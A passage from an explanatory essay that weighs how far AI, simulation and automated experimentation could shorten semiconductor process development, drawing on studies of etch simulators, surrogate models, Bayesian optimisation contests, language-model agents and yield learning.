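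Making better masks could save more time than making masks faster. If inverse lithography lets a layer print reliably despite small focus errors, engineers may need fewer runs to find settings that work. A better mask may also sometimes let a chipmaker print a layer in one exposure instead of two. That would remove several steps from the processing of every wafer and slightly shorten each later learning cycle.

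## Whether simulation can replace test wafers

The resist model used to design a mask still must be calibrated on wafers, and resist is only one of many materials in a process. If engineers could calculate what every step does to a wafer, they could try out a process in days instead of waiting months for the fab. They already simulate many steps, but no single program can follow a process from individual atoms to a working chip, so they use separate programs at different scales and feed the results of one into the next.

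| Simulation | What goes in | What comes out | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-mechanical calculation | Types and positions of atoms | Energies and forces | A few hundred atoms for a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) |
| Machine-learned force field | Types and positions of atoms, after training on quantum calculations | Movement of the atoms | Thousands of atoms or more, usually for nanoseconds |
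| Plasma model | Gas flows, pressure, power, chamber shape | Particles that reach the wafer, and their energies | A whole chamber |
| Surface-profile model | Arriving particles, reaction rates, mask opening | Shape of a trench or film | One or a few features, for a whole step |
| Transistor model | Shape, materials, added impurities | Currents and voltages | One or a few transistors |
| Virtual fabrication | Layout and list of steps | Three-dimensional structure | A small piece of a chip, through many steps |

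*Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the newest nodes need atomic-level control, because even a minor deviation in one step can cause leakage or a broken connection. Chipmakers keep their exact tolerances secret, but if a feature 15 nanometres wide could be off by 10%, the allowed error would be 1.5 nanometres, about six times the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms.

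### Atoms and chemical bonds

The most detailed simulations calculate the arrangement of electrons around a given set of atoms. An exact calculation is too slow for more than a few atoms, so chemists usually use an approximation called density functional theory (DFT), which gives the energy of that arrangement. They can compare energies along the path of a reaction to estimate how easily it happens, for instance whether a gas molecule will react with a surface or bounce off.

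These calculations have become much faster. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its software made TSMC's chemistry simulations for material design 50 times as fast on average. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing*, a post about its work with the toolmaker Applied Materials, describes DFT simulations that used to take five days on 64 conventional processor cores and now take about two hours on one graphics processor. An engineer can therefore compare dozens of molecules in the time that one used to take. The speed-up does much less to increase the size of the structures that can be simulated, because the computing time for DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. In the same computing time, a 50-fold speed-up allows fewer than four times as many atoms, in a block about 1.5 times as wide.

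Faster computing also leaves the error of the approximation unchanged, and reaction rates are very sensitive to that error:

rate ∝ exp(−E / kT)

Here E is the reaction's energy barrier, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 400 °C, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in E, which is common for DFT, makes the calculated rate wrong by a factor of nearly six. To calculate the rate to within 10%, a chemist would need to know E to within about 0.005 electronvolts.

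Engineers looking for a new EUV resist particularly need to know how strongly its molecules absorb the light, and DFT can also get this wrong. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) states that DFT does not accurately model absorption in resist molecules with iodine, which chemists add to increase absorption. Larger resist models that use the absorption as an input then start from a wrong number.

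A machine-learned force field can handle more atoms than DFT because it needs only a small fraction of the computation. It is a neural network trained on many DFT results to predict the force on each atom. A program moves every atom a tiny distance according to these forces, calculates the new forces and repeats.

An, Oh and colleagues (2025), from Seoul National University and the memory maker SK hynix, used such force fields to simulate an etch in *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching*. They simulated firing thousands of ions, one at a time, at a block of silicon dioxide or silicon nitride 3 by 3 nanometres across and 6 nanometres thick. The silicon dioxide block would hold roughly 3,600 atoms. The force fields' energies differed from DFT by an average of 15 to 18 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and the amount of material each ion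 removed mostly agreed with experiments.

The simulation was less accurate on a harder test. In an earlier experiment, ions of carbon and fluorine first etched silicon dioxide and then began to coat it with a carbon film. The surface lost about 2 nanometres before coating outpaced etching. In the simulation it lost more than 10, an error several times the 1.5-nanometre yardstick.

An and colleagues suspect that the cause was their treatment of the time between impacts. At an ion flux of 10^16 per square centimetre per second, an ion would hit an area this small about once a millisecond, but simulating more than some picoseconds of each impact would take too much computation. The team therefore assumed that all stable reaction products had time to escape, and removed them after each impact, however deep they were. When they removed only products within 2 nanometres of the surface, the result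 came closer to the experiment. But they had picked that depth arbitrarily, and there were too few experiments to fit a depth for every type of ion and energy.

Training a force field for each combination of materials takes a lot of work, so researchers also build universal ones that cover many elements. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) found a serious flaw in one called 7net-0. Two atoms less than about 0.08 nanometres apart should repel each other strongly, but 7net-0's calculated energy suddenly drops at that range. In a real etch, ions with hundreds of electronvolts of energy push atoms that close together. 7net-0 had small errors on gentler impacts, so a test limited to those would have missed the problem. An and colleagues avoided the problem by using a standard formula for repulsion at short range.

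### Plasmas and trenches

To simulate an etch, engineers need to know which particles hit the surface and how hard. Plasma models calculate this from the recipe and the shape of the chamber. They solve for gas flow, electric fields and chemical reactions together, so one run can take days. A surface-profile model then calculates how the particles carve a trench or build up a film. It treats the surface as a moving boundary rather than tracking individual atoms, so it can simulate a whole feature for the full length of a step.

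Some profile models are very simple. *Enhancing Conformality in Atomic Layer Deposition through Low Growth Per Cycle* (2026) models a method that builds up a film in very thin layers, one cycle at a time. It includes only how gas spreads along a narrow channel and how molecules attach to the walls. The model predicts that when each patch of wall can hold fewer molecules, the film is thinner and reaches further into the channel. This helps in choosing a chemistry, but someone still has to find out how many molecules the wall can hold.

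In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026), Jia, Shah and colleagues at Purdue University and the memory maker Micron compared a simulator's predicted trench profiles with real trenches. The Bosch process cuts deep trenches by alternately etching silicon and coating the sidewalls. The team measured about 20 trenches for each of two recipes under an electron microscope and kept some back for testing. With default values scaled to each recipe, the simulator was off by an average of 82 to 85% on the depth of the test trenches.

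Jia and colleagues then adjusted eight numbers, which describe the flow of particles to the surface, until the simulator matched the other trenches. A language model suggested some of the adjustments. After this calibration, the simulator's average depth error on the test trenches was 2.5% for one recipe and 0.8% for the other.

In absolute terms, these errors were 0.78 and 0.15 micrometres, about 500 and 100 times the yardstick. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the trenches were up to 47 micrometres deep. A 2.5% error in a trench 50 nanometres deep would be only 1.25 nanometres.

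But the test was also easy, because the test trenches used the same recipe as the calibration trenches and differed only in opening width and number of etching cycles. Depth depends mainly on the number of cycles. With the first recipe, all three trenches etched for 20 cycles had depths within 5% of one another, so an engineer who had measured one could have predicted the others without a simulator. The sidewall angles were similar too. Guessing 90 degrees every time would never have been wrong by much more than 2 degrees, while the calibrated simulator was wrong by more than 0.8 degrees on average.

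Process engineers more often need to know what will happen when they change the recipe, but Jia and colleagues calibrated each recipe separately. Engineers can't read the eight numbers off a tool's settings, and the right values may differ between tools or recipes.

### Fast copies of slow simulations

AI can make plasma and profile simulations almost instant. NVIDIA's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* describes surrogate models, which are AI models trained on conventional simulation results to predict new cases in seconds. In October 2026, NVIDIA announced that its software had helped Lam Research cut the time for plasma prediction from days to as little as milliseconds. On a product page, NVIDIA makes the same claim for simulations of etching and deposition chambers in general.

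Speedups are much smaller when the computer still has to do the full calculation. Lam Research expects some of its etch models to run up to 30 times as fast. Applied Materials claims a speedup of up to 35 times for ACE+, its program for simulating chambers and the surfaces they produce, enough to finish a week-long study in a day. *Nvidia ускорит расчёты взаимодействий атомов и молекул на GPU для производства чипов* (2026), a news report on NVIDIA's October announcement, cautions that such figures come from different programs and are measured against different baselines, and that a faster calculation is not necessarily more accurate.

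A surrogate reproduces the errors of the simulator it learned from. A surrogate that perfectly copied the uncalibrated etch simulator in Jia and colleagues' study would have run in milliseconds, but it would still have got the depth wrong by more than 80%.

A surrogate can also add errors. *AI4Plasma II* (2026) warns that a surrogate with a low average error across the whole plasma may still be inaccurate near the wafer, where the etching happens. Many plasma surrogates also assume one fixed chamber shape, so an engineer who changed the gap between the electrodes might need new training data. If training took 1,000 simulations of two days each, a company that could run 100 at once would need 20 days. That is worthwhile for a chamber that will be in use for years, but perhaps not for a chemistry that engineers may drop next week.

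Surrogate models are often tested only on simulated data. Yanguas-Gil and Elam (2025), in *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition*, trained neural networks to predict how long a deposition step must run to coat a deep, narrow hole all the way down. Given the film thickness in two partly coated holes, the networks predicted the time to within 10%. However, both the thicknesses and the correct times came from a simulation. If the simulation is realistic, two short experiments could replace a long series, but that would need checking on a wafer.

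Surrogates can also learn from experiments and production data, which could correct some of a simulator's errors. IT之家's *英伟达称 AI 重塑芯片工厂*, a report on an article NVIDIA published on 3 November 2026, mentions this possibility but says that important process changes will still need detailed simulation, experiments and review by engineers.

### Transistors and whole structures

A device simulator can calculate how much current a transistor will carry once engineers know its shape and materials. Synopsys has made its simulator 12 times as fast by running it on graphics processors, according to NVIDIA. Applied Materials' Ginestra program calculates how atomic defects in the thin films around the gate affect a transistor's performance and reliability. NVIDIA says Ginestra now runs up to 10 times as fast as it did on conventional processors. But Ginestra relies on measurements of real films, which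 engineers must first make.

Small errors in the structure can have large electrical effects. A transistor's threshold voltage is the voltage at which it switches on. At room temperature, a shift of 60 millivolts in the threshold can change the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor tenfold. A simulation that got the threshold wrong by 30 millivolts could therefore get the leakage wrong by a factor of about three.

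Circuit designers need simpler transistor models, which engineers build by fitting equations to measurements or simulations. NVIDIA's *Alsemy Accelerates Chip Modeling From Months to Minutes With Physics-Informed AI* claims that a South Korean company, Alsemy, has greatly shortened this work. Customers might get their design kits sooner, but the fab would still have to learn to make the transistor.

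Virtual fabrication simulates the whole sequence of steps used to make a small piece of a chip. Lam Research's SEMulator3D, for example, models etching, deposition and lithography steps in order and displays the resulting structure. Lam Research plans to use it to help train about 3,500 students over five years, because few universities can afford a fab for them to practise in (Lam Research, 2026).

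This kind of program is good at finding geometrical conflicts. If a film from step 50 is a nanometre too thick, the program can show that the contact at step 350 no longer fits. Engineers can try thousands of such variations without using a wafer. This answers part of Coleman's objection about interactions between distant steps. But if the film leaves a residue that later spoils the contact, the program will miss it unless someone has included that reaction in the model.

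NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* claims that simulating processes and transistors cuts development from years to months. However, chipmakers have used such simulations for decades, and N2 still took about six years, so the present schedule already includes much of the benefit. The post says SK hynix is building surrogate models of etching so that engineers can evaluate tens of thousands of cases. It says this would let simulation go beyond "qualitative guidance", a more modest description of current simulation than the claim about development time. The post gives no error figures from wafers.

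### New materials

AI can also search for new materials. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. In the same year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reportedly made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted, in 17 days.

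Chemists led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that it had misread its X-ray measurements, and that many of its products were known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than in the predicted structures. Other critics found little evidence that GNoME's predictions were both new and useful.

Even a new and useful compound needs much more work before a fab can use it as a film. Chemists need a gas or liquid that will deposit it evenly, often below about 400 °C so that the heat doesn't damage wiring already on the wafer. The film must stick to the layers around it, survive the later steps and contaminate nothing, and engineers must be able to etch it. Hafnium oxide was already familiar when researchers began to study it seriously as a gate insulator in the 1990s, but Intel didn't sell processors with it until 2007. Better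 prediction would have done little to help researchers find hafnium oxide, though it might have helped them choose how to deposit it.

### Better approximations and missing inputs

An optimist could reply to Coleman's demand for essentially perfect physics that finding better approximations is desk work, at which superhuman AI should excel. DFT made useful chemistry calculations possible without an exact solution, and machine-learned force fields then made it possible to simulate thousands of atoms without any new law of physics. An AI might find a method that is ten times as accurate as DFT and takes no more compute, or a way to calculate what happens in the millisecond between two ion impacts without following every atom. There is no obvious reason either should be impossible.

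Even a perfect plasma model would need accurate inputs, and tools don't fully measure some of them, such as the state of the chamber walls. Each etch can leave a thin deposit on the walls. Reactive atoms such as fluorine may be lost when they hit one kind of deposit but bounce off another, so the same recipe can etch at different speeds depending on what the tool processed before and when a technician last cleaned it.

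Contamination is even harder to simulate, because engineers may not know it is there. Suppose a fab allows 10^10 iron atoms per square centimetre of wafer. On average, that is one atom for every 1,100 patches of the size An and colleagues simulated. A simulation could calculate the damage from an iron atom, but only if someone included one. The surrounding air can also matter. *Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* (2025) cites studies of how oxygen and the environment affect metal-oxide EUV resists.

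The sceptics' argument is weaker when they count unknown reactions among the missing inputs, because quantum mechanics determines how atoms react whether or not a chemist has listed the reaction. An and colleagues gave their force fields no list of reactions, and carbon films still formed in the simulation. With a good enough method, an AI could discover many reactions between known materials by calculation alone, but it would still miss a reaction with a substance that nobody knew was present.

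An AI could also infer some of a simulation's inputs from their effects. Jia and colleagues, for example, used measurements of a few trenches to estimate particle flows they couldn't observe. A superhuman AI might work out the state of the chamber walls from the tool's logs and the light the plasma gives off, without using extra wafers. But it would need data from the real chamber, and would have to update its estimate whenever the chamber changed.

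Some outcomes remain uncertain even with complete inputs. Photons arrive at random, and Wu and colleagues give the average number that strike an area A as

N = D × A × λ / (h × c)

D is the dose of light energy per unit area, λ is the wavelength, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The actual number of photons typically varies by √N. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 EUV photons strike a square 10 nanometres on a side, with a variation of 45, or about 2%. If the resist absorbs only a fifth of them, the variation grows to 5%.

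A simulation can estimate how often this randomness will ruin a contact hole, but not which hole it will ruin. On a chip with billions of holes, even a failure rate of one in a billion matters. To measure such a low rate directly, engineers would have to print and test a vast number of holes.

### How accurate a simulation would have to be

A simulation needs much less accuracy to rule out bad recipes than to replace a full run. If one recipe etches 10 nanometres deeper than another, a simulation with a 3-nanometre error will still usually rank them correctly. Speed also matters. When a short loop takes a week, a five-day simulation saves little time, but a two-hour simulation lets engineers reject many recipes before the first wafer starts.

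To replace a full run, the simulation would have to get every step right. The table gives the chance that every step would actually come out within tolerance if engineers chose settings that the simulation predicted would be exactly on target. Errors at different steps are assumed to be independent and normally distributed, and the typical error is the standard deviation.

| Typical error | 1 step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
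|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 1% | almost 0 |
| A third of the tolerance | 99.7% | 76% | 7% |
| A quarter of the tolerance | 99.99% | 99% | 94% |

A quarter of a 1.5-nanometre tolerance is just under 0.4 nanometres, less than twice the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. A new node reuses many familiar steps, so the column for 100 steps may be more realistic, and it allows a slightly larger error. But real errors are not independent. If the simulation is wrong about one gas, it may be wrong at every step that uses that gas.

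This standard covers only dimensions. To predict yield, a simulation would also have to account for particles and residues, and engineers discover many sources of these only by finding the defects they cause.

Simulation is therefore most likely to replace short loops, especially for familiar materials in a chamber that engineers have recently measured. It could also make some full runs unnecessary by ruling out bad choices. In the earlier example of a 154-week schedule, cutting two of the eight cycles would save 32 weeks, about a fifth of the total.

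## How few experiments a better experimenter would need

Simulation can rule out many bad recipes, but engineers still have to find a good one on real wafers. The number of trials they need depends on how much they know at the start and how well they use each result to choose the next trial. Several studies have compared people with algorithms at this task, nearly always on a single process step.

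### Choosing the next recipe

Bayesian optimisation is a common method for choosing experiments when each one is expensive. A program fits a model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then uses a rule to pick the next test, adds the result and fits the model again. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) calls the model a "surrogate model" and the rule an "acquisition function", which are the standard terms.

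The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Suppose engineers want a fast etch. Before any test, they expect a recipe to etch at m = 80 nanometres per minute, give or take s = 20. They try one recipe and measure y = 100. If another recipe has a similarity k to the first, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model gives

prediction = m + k(y − m)

uncertainty = s√(1 − k²)

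A close relative with k = 0.9 gets a prediction of 98 and an uncertainty of 8.7. A very different recipe with k = 0.2 gets a prediction of 84 and an uncertainty of 19.6. One simple rule then picks the recipe with the highest score:

score = prediction + κ × uncertainty

The close relative scores higher when κ = 1, by 107 to 104, but the very different recipe scores higher when κ = 2, by 123 to 115. A low κ makes the program refine the best recipe it has found, so if κ is too low, it may never get past the first decent one. Raising κ makes the program explore more, which wastes wafers if κ is too high.

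In its basic form, the method includes no knowledge of plasmas or chemistry, so the program has to learn from wafers what any process engineer already knows, such as which settings usually make an etch faster.

### Engineers against algorithms

In 2023, Kanarik and colleagues tested what this lack of knowledge costs. Their study, the benchmark of its time, gave engineers and Bayesian optimisation algorithms the same simulated task, etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe had 11 settings. For each one tested, the simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, all of which had to meet their targets. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000 regardless of size.

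A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of success. That estimate comes from 35,000 random recipes, which implies that only about one of them worked. In *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a talk about the study, Gottscho put the number of possible recipes for a chipmaking step at more than 100 trillion. If that applied to this etch, about three billion recipes would work, but a player guessing at random would still need about 33,000 tries to find one.

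The best engineer met the target for $105,000, which would pay for 84 recipes in 21 batches of four. The engineers all made quick progress at first and then slowed down, because correcting one measurement often spoiled another. They changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes.

Three algorithms made 100 attempts each, starting with 32 random recipes and then choosing one recipe at a time. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the other attempts continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000. The pricing favoured the engineers, whose recipes cost $1,250 each in batches of four, while the algorithms' recipes cost $2,000 each because they were run one at a time. But even at $1,250 per recipe, that attempt would have cost more than $400,000.

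The researchers then had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it without further help. The engineer handed over the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent working alone.

The total cost formed a V when plotted against the amount of data the engineer supplied. At the earliest of five handover points, the algorithms beat the engineer's solo cost in only 20 to 43% of attempts, because they had too little data. Costs fell until the third point, as each extra result helped the algorithm more than it cost. They then rose, because the engineer was paying for recipes no better than those the algorithm would have chosen. In *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2023), Keren Kanarik said that all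 the human players seemed to be "shooting in the dark" in this final stage, and that experience made no difference.

Senior engineers needed only about half the money that juniors did, probably because in the early stage they could predict roughly how each setting would affect the hole and so avoid most of the bad recipes. The best engineer's narrower ranges for the settings were enough to raise a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%.

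This favours the optimists, since it shows that prior knowledge can replace experiments. A superhuman AI would know at least as much as the best engineer and could adjust all 11 settings at once, as the algorithms did. It should therefore be able to do it for less than $52,000. The 2023 algorithms also did not use the pictures of the hole, which an AI could.

Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will always need fresh data near the target, where settings interact in complicated ways and general knowledge is too imprecise. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that a recipe run today would probably not give exactly the same result as three years ago, because of variables that nobody tracks. Even a type of etch that the industry has used for 50 years needs retuning for a new tool or stack of films. This is a good argument that engineers will always need some experiments, but not that they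 will need dozens.

The contest was also easier than real development. The simulator reproduced real etches only qualitatively. Its coarse grid made results vary by about 2 nanometres either way, but the simulator left out the larger variations between real wafers, tools and measurements.

The study measured cost but not calendar time. Kanarik thought that halving the cost might roughly halve the time, but the time depends on how many batches are run one after another. Suppose the engineer spent $30,000 on six batches of four recipes before handing over to the algorithm. The remaining $22,000 would pay for 11 batches of one recipe each, making 17 batches in all, compared with 21 for the engineer alone. Halving the cost would then reduce the number of batches by only about a fifth. An algorithm that proposed several recipes per batch could avoid some of this delay.

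### Fifteen bits

Information theory gives a rough lower bound on the number of tests. Finding a target that one random recipe in 33,000 would hit takes

log₂(1/0.00003) ≈ 15 bits

or the answers to 15 yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. Because the 0.003% comes from about one success, the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 20 bits.

A test that reports only success or failure provides very little information when nearly every recipe fails, averaging about 0.0005 bits for a random recipe. Measurements provide far more. If plausible recipes give holes that vary in width by 60 nanometres, and a measurement is accurate to 2 nanometres either way, it can distinguish about 15 widths, which is nearly 4 bits. Six such measurements would provide more than 20 bits if they were independent. In practice, their information overlaps, since a hole that is too wide at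 the top is often too wide further down.

Suppose each test provides only 5 useful bits. The first n − 1 tests must provide the 15 bits that the experimenter needs to choose the last recipe correctly:

(n − 1) × 5 ≥ 15, so n = 4

Testing four recipes one after another would cost $8,000 at the contest's prices and take 4 rounds instead of 21. An experimenter who started from the best engineer's narrower ranges would need 8.5 bits of information, which three tests would provide.

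An experimenter can get by with few experiments only if they already know how the results depend on the settings. If a hole comes out 30 nanometres too wide in the middle, someone who knows which settings widen the middle can correct it, while anyone else has to run more tests to find out. A fairly simple model of one measurement, with a constant, a slope and a curvature for each of the 11 settings, and an interaction for each pair, has 78 coefficients. Fitting it without prior knowledge takes at least 78 recipes, close to the 84 that the best engineer used. Most of the experiments in such a search go towards learning how the process behaves, and a superhuman AI might learn much of that from physics, old data and simulation.

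Jia and colleagues calibrated an etch simulator by running repeated trials on a computer, reusing the same few trench measurements. This shows how a better experimenter could need fewer physical experiments.

In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), Gu, Ying and colleagues claim a result close to the bound. They trained a small neural network on an emulator, a fast imitation of the etching tool, to propose a recipe for a desired hole. The network then met the etch targets from the 2023 contest in five iterations on the simulated tool. They compare this with 84 for the senior engineer and at least 20 for the engineer and algorithm together.

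The comparison is unfair because the 84 and the 20 come from the earlier study, which used its own simulator, and the five iterations don't include the practice on the emulator. The method also uses the tool's sensitivity to each setting to correct the network. A simulation can calculate these sensitivities, but on a real tool, engineers might have to measure them by changing each of the 11 settings in turn. That would add 11 trials to each iteration, increasing the total from five to 60. The emulator's sensitivities might be accurate enough to avoid this, but confirming that would require a test on real wafers.

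### Language models as experimenters

Language models offer another source of prior knowledge. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on simulated atomic layer deposition, which exposes a surface to two gases in turn. Each gas stops reacting once it has covered the surface, and the agents had to find the shortest dose of each gas that would still cover it.

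The agents mostly needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human experts use. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes needed nearly ten times as many, though it also had to tune the pauses between doses. In one set of trials, telling the agent that one of the gases probably had a low vapour pressure reduced the average from 21 experiments to 13.

The agents sometimes ran too few experiments to reach a reliable answer. In one variant of the task, the film kept growing for as long as the dose lasted, so the process wasn't self-limiting as it should be. The agents recognised this in only 14 of 30 runs, and they tended to miss it when they hadn't tried long enough doses. In one set of ten runs on a normal process, the agent recommended a recipe it had never tested three times. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. But any experimenter can use fewer tests by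 stopping early, so a low count means little unless somebody checks the answer.

Language models also know least about the processes a new node is most likely to need help with. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reports a test in which models had to choose the right chemicals in a deposition tool to grow a given film. GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 out of 1 and o3 scored 0.96. The models generally did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on counter-intuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal. A superhuman AI might work out such chemistry from first principles, but this test mostly measures how well models recall and apply published chemistry.

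Combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation seems to help. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites work in which the two together did better than Bayesian optimisation alone, particularly when the language model supplied the first hypotheses. In some settings, the language model did as well or better by itself. A similar combination won the 2023 contest, with an engineer in the language model's place.

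### Trials on real machines

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses each experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and instruments send the result back to the program. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Japanese company NTT that automated most of this loop. The system deposited gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics, on wafers about 5 centimetres across. Bayesian optimisation chose the temperature, electrical power and two gas flows. People still loaded up to five wafers at a time and carried each finished film to the optical instrument.

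The system made 66 films, and the 56th was the best. It scored 182 on an optical measure of disorder (lower is better), compared with 280 for the best film anyone had previously made by this method, and a repeat scored 184. The same settings also worked on a different base material without further tuning, which is encouraging evidence that knowledge can transfer from one process to another. But the program had optimised only the optical measure, and the film conducted almost no electricity. That suits some devices, but an engineer who needed a conducting film would have had to do more experiments.

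In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used a program to tune 11 settings across three passes of a laser on an industrial machine that cuts finished wafers into chips. To limit the number of expensive tests, the program first searched for settings that produced clean cuts under a microscope, and a technician broke chips to measure their strength only later. The program ran for 109 iterations on bare silicon and 174 on product wafers, sometimes with more than one recipe per iteration.

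On the product wafers, the algorithm's search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer typically has two to four weeks and two or three wafers for the same job, so the algorithm saved neither time nor wafers. It did let a technician do work that normally requires an expert. One of its recipes cut 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for the engineer's. An engineer then refined that recipe and raised the speed to 4.03. In the 2023 contest, the successful order was the opposite, with the algorithm improving on a person's work.

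The product-wafer search started with some of what the program had learned from bare silicon, such as how quickly results change as each setting changes. It still took more iterations than the bare-silicon search, probably because product wafers have more layers and chip more easily. There was no second search from scratch for comparison, so we can't tell how much the earlier knowledge reduced the number of iterations. Leeftink and colleagues also used their final model to find a faster recipe without running new experiments. The recipe was fast, but it cracked the corners of an unacceptable 16% of the chips. The model was extrapolating beyond its data, which supports Kanarik and colleagues' view that fresh tests remain necessary.

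| Search | Equipment | Settings | Recipes tried | Recipes per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanarik and colleagues, best engineer | Simulated | 11 | about 84 | 8 |
| Kanarik and colleagues, engineer then algorithm | Simulated | 11 | 26 to 42 | 2 to 4 |
| Yanguas-Gil, language-model agents | Simulated | 2 | mostly 10 to 15 | 5 to 8 |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | Real | 4 | 56 to reach the best film | 14 |
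| Leeftink and colleagues, bare silicon | Real | 11 | at least 109 | at least 10 |
| Leeftink and colleagues, product wafers | Real | 11 | at least 174 | at least 16 |

The range of 26 to 42 recipes comes from dividing the median cost of $52,000 by the price per recipe in batches of one or four. The tasks differ too much to rank the searches, but all these searches used at least two recipes per setting, and those on real equipment used ten or more. The information bound of four tests for 11 settings would be about 0.4 per setting. A better experimenter could therefore need far fewer recipes, but no trial on real hardware has come close to the bound.

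### From one step to a thousand

All of these searches began with a fixed goal, such as a hole of a certain width. In process development, the goal for each step may be wrong. For example, heating a film can improve its crystal structure but also make neighbouring layers mix. The best recipe for the film alone might ruin the transistor, and engineers may discover this only after a full run. They would then have to change the goal and tune the step again.

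Tuning the whole process in one search is far harder than tuning its steps separately. Leeftink and colleagues consider 11 settings to be about as many as traditional Bayesian optimisation can handle effectively. A process of 1,000 steps with 11 settings per step has 11,000 settings, and the simple model with slopes, curvatures and pairwise interactions would need about 60 million coefficients for each quantity measured. Most of the interactions must be negligible, because otherwise nobody could develop a process. An AI with a deep understanding of the physics could ignore most of them, while a program without that knowledge would have far too few wafers to find out which ones matter.

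Teams also tune many steps at the same time. If 20 teams each need ten weeks of short loops and AI halves the time for 19 of them, the full run still can't start until the last team finishes, after ten weeks. If all 20 finish in five weeks, the full run starts five weeks sooner but takes as long as before.

Better experiments save the most time when they reduce the number of full runs. Suppose a node has 100 new steps, and each one, after tuning in short loops, has a 95% chance of working in the complete process. About five steps will fail in the first full run. If that run exposes all five, and each repair also has a 95% chance of working, the second run has a 77% chance of being free of these faults. But one fault can hide another. For example, a broken contact stops engineers from testing the circuit behind it. If each run exposes only two faults, engineers need three runs to find all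 five and a fourth to confirm the repairs. In the earlier 154-week schedule, cutting the number of full cycles from eight to four would save 64 weeks.

If more thorough tuning raised each step's chance of working from 95% to 99%, only one step would fail on average, and the first full run's chance of success would rise from less than 1% to 37%. A chipmaker in a hurry might therefore have its AI run as many short loops as engineers do now and use the extra information to make each step more reliable before the first full run.

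## Measurement, defects and yield on real wafers

The first complete wafers from a new process have defects that nobody predicted, however carefully engineers tuned each step. Bohn and Lapré's *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* reports that yields sometimes start well below 50%. Engineers raise them by tracing one cause of defects after another. AI could do much of this reasoning, but only from what the fab's instruments can detect.

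### From a defect to a fix

Suppose a new process leaves specks of metal between neighbouring wires. An optical inspection tool scans the wafer, compares each chip with the ones beside it, which should look identical, and maps the places that differ. An electron microscope then takes detailed pictures of some of those places, and the X-rays that the specks give off under its beam reveal what they contain. On the map, a curved scratch suggests damage from a polishing tool, while a ring near the edge suggests uneven gas flow or temperature across the wafer.

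Electrical tests find faults that inspection misses. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) describes a test of special patterns on the wafer, which fabs almost always run just before sending the wafer for chip-by-chip testing. If a chain of 10,000 contacts fails to conduct, engineers work out which contact has failed, cut a thin slice through it and examine the slice in an electron microscope. Preparing the slice can take a skilled technician hours and destroys the chip.

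The next task is to find the tool responsible, usually by comparing the histories of good and bad lots. Suppose four identical tools share the work at one step, and six bad lots all went through the same tool. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,024. But if a process has 1,000 such steps, about one of them will show this pattern by luck. With ten bad lots, the chance of seeing it by luck at any step falls to about 0.4%. An engineer who understands the physics can also rule out most steps without waiting for more bad lots. A development line may have only one tool for a step, so every lot goes through it and engineers have to look for changes over time instead.

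Bohn and Lapré call such comparisons natural experiments, because they use the variation that arises in normal production. They are inexpensive and can cover huge numbers of wafers, which suits AI. But they can't show what an untried change would do, and it is hard to separate the effects of two causes that vary together. Engineers therefore test a fix in a controlled experiment before they return a tool to production.

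The usual controlled experiment is a split lot. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) studied fabs where half the wafers got the new recipe and engineers compared the final yields of the two halves. After a process's first year, most successful changes raised yield by only 0.5 to 3%. It would take 19 compounded gains of 2% to raise yield from 55% to 80%.

### Systematic and random defects

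A systematic defect appears wherever the same conditions recur. For example, a certain pattern may always print too narrow, or contacts near the wafer's edge may always be too shallow. In principle, engineers could predict such a defect from the layout and the recipes, and a better model might help them prevent it before they process the first wafer.

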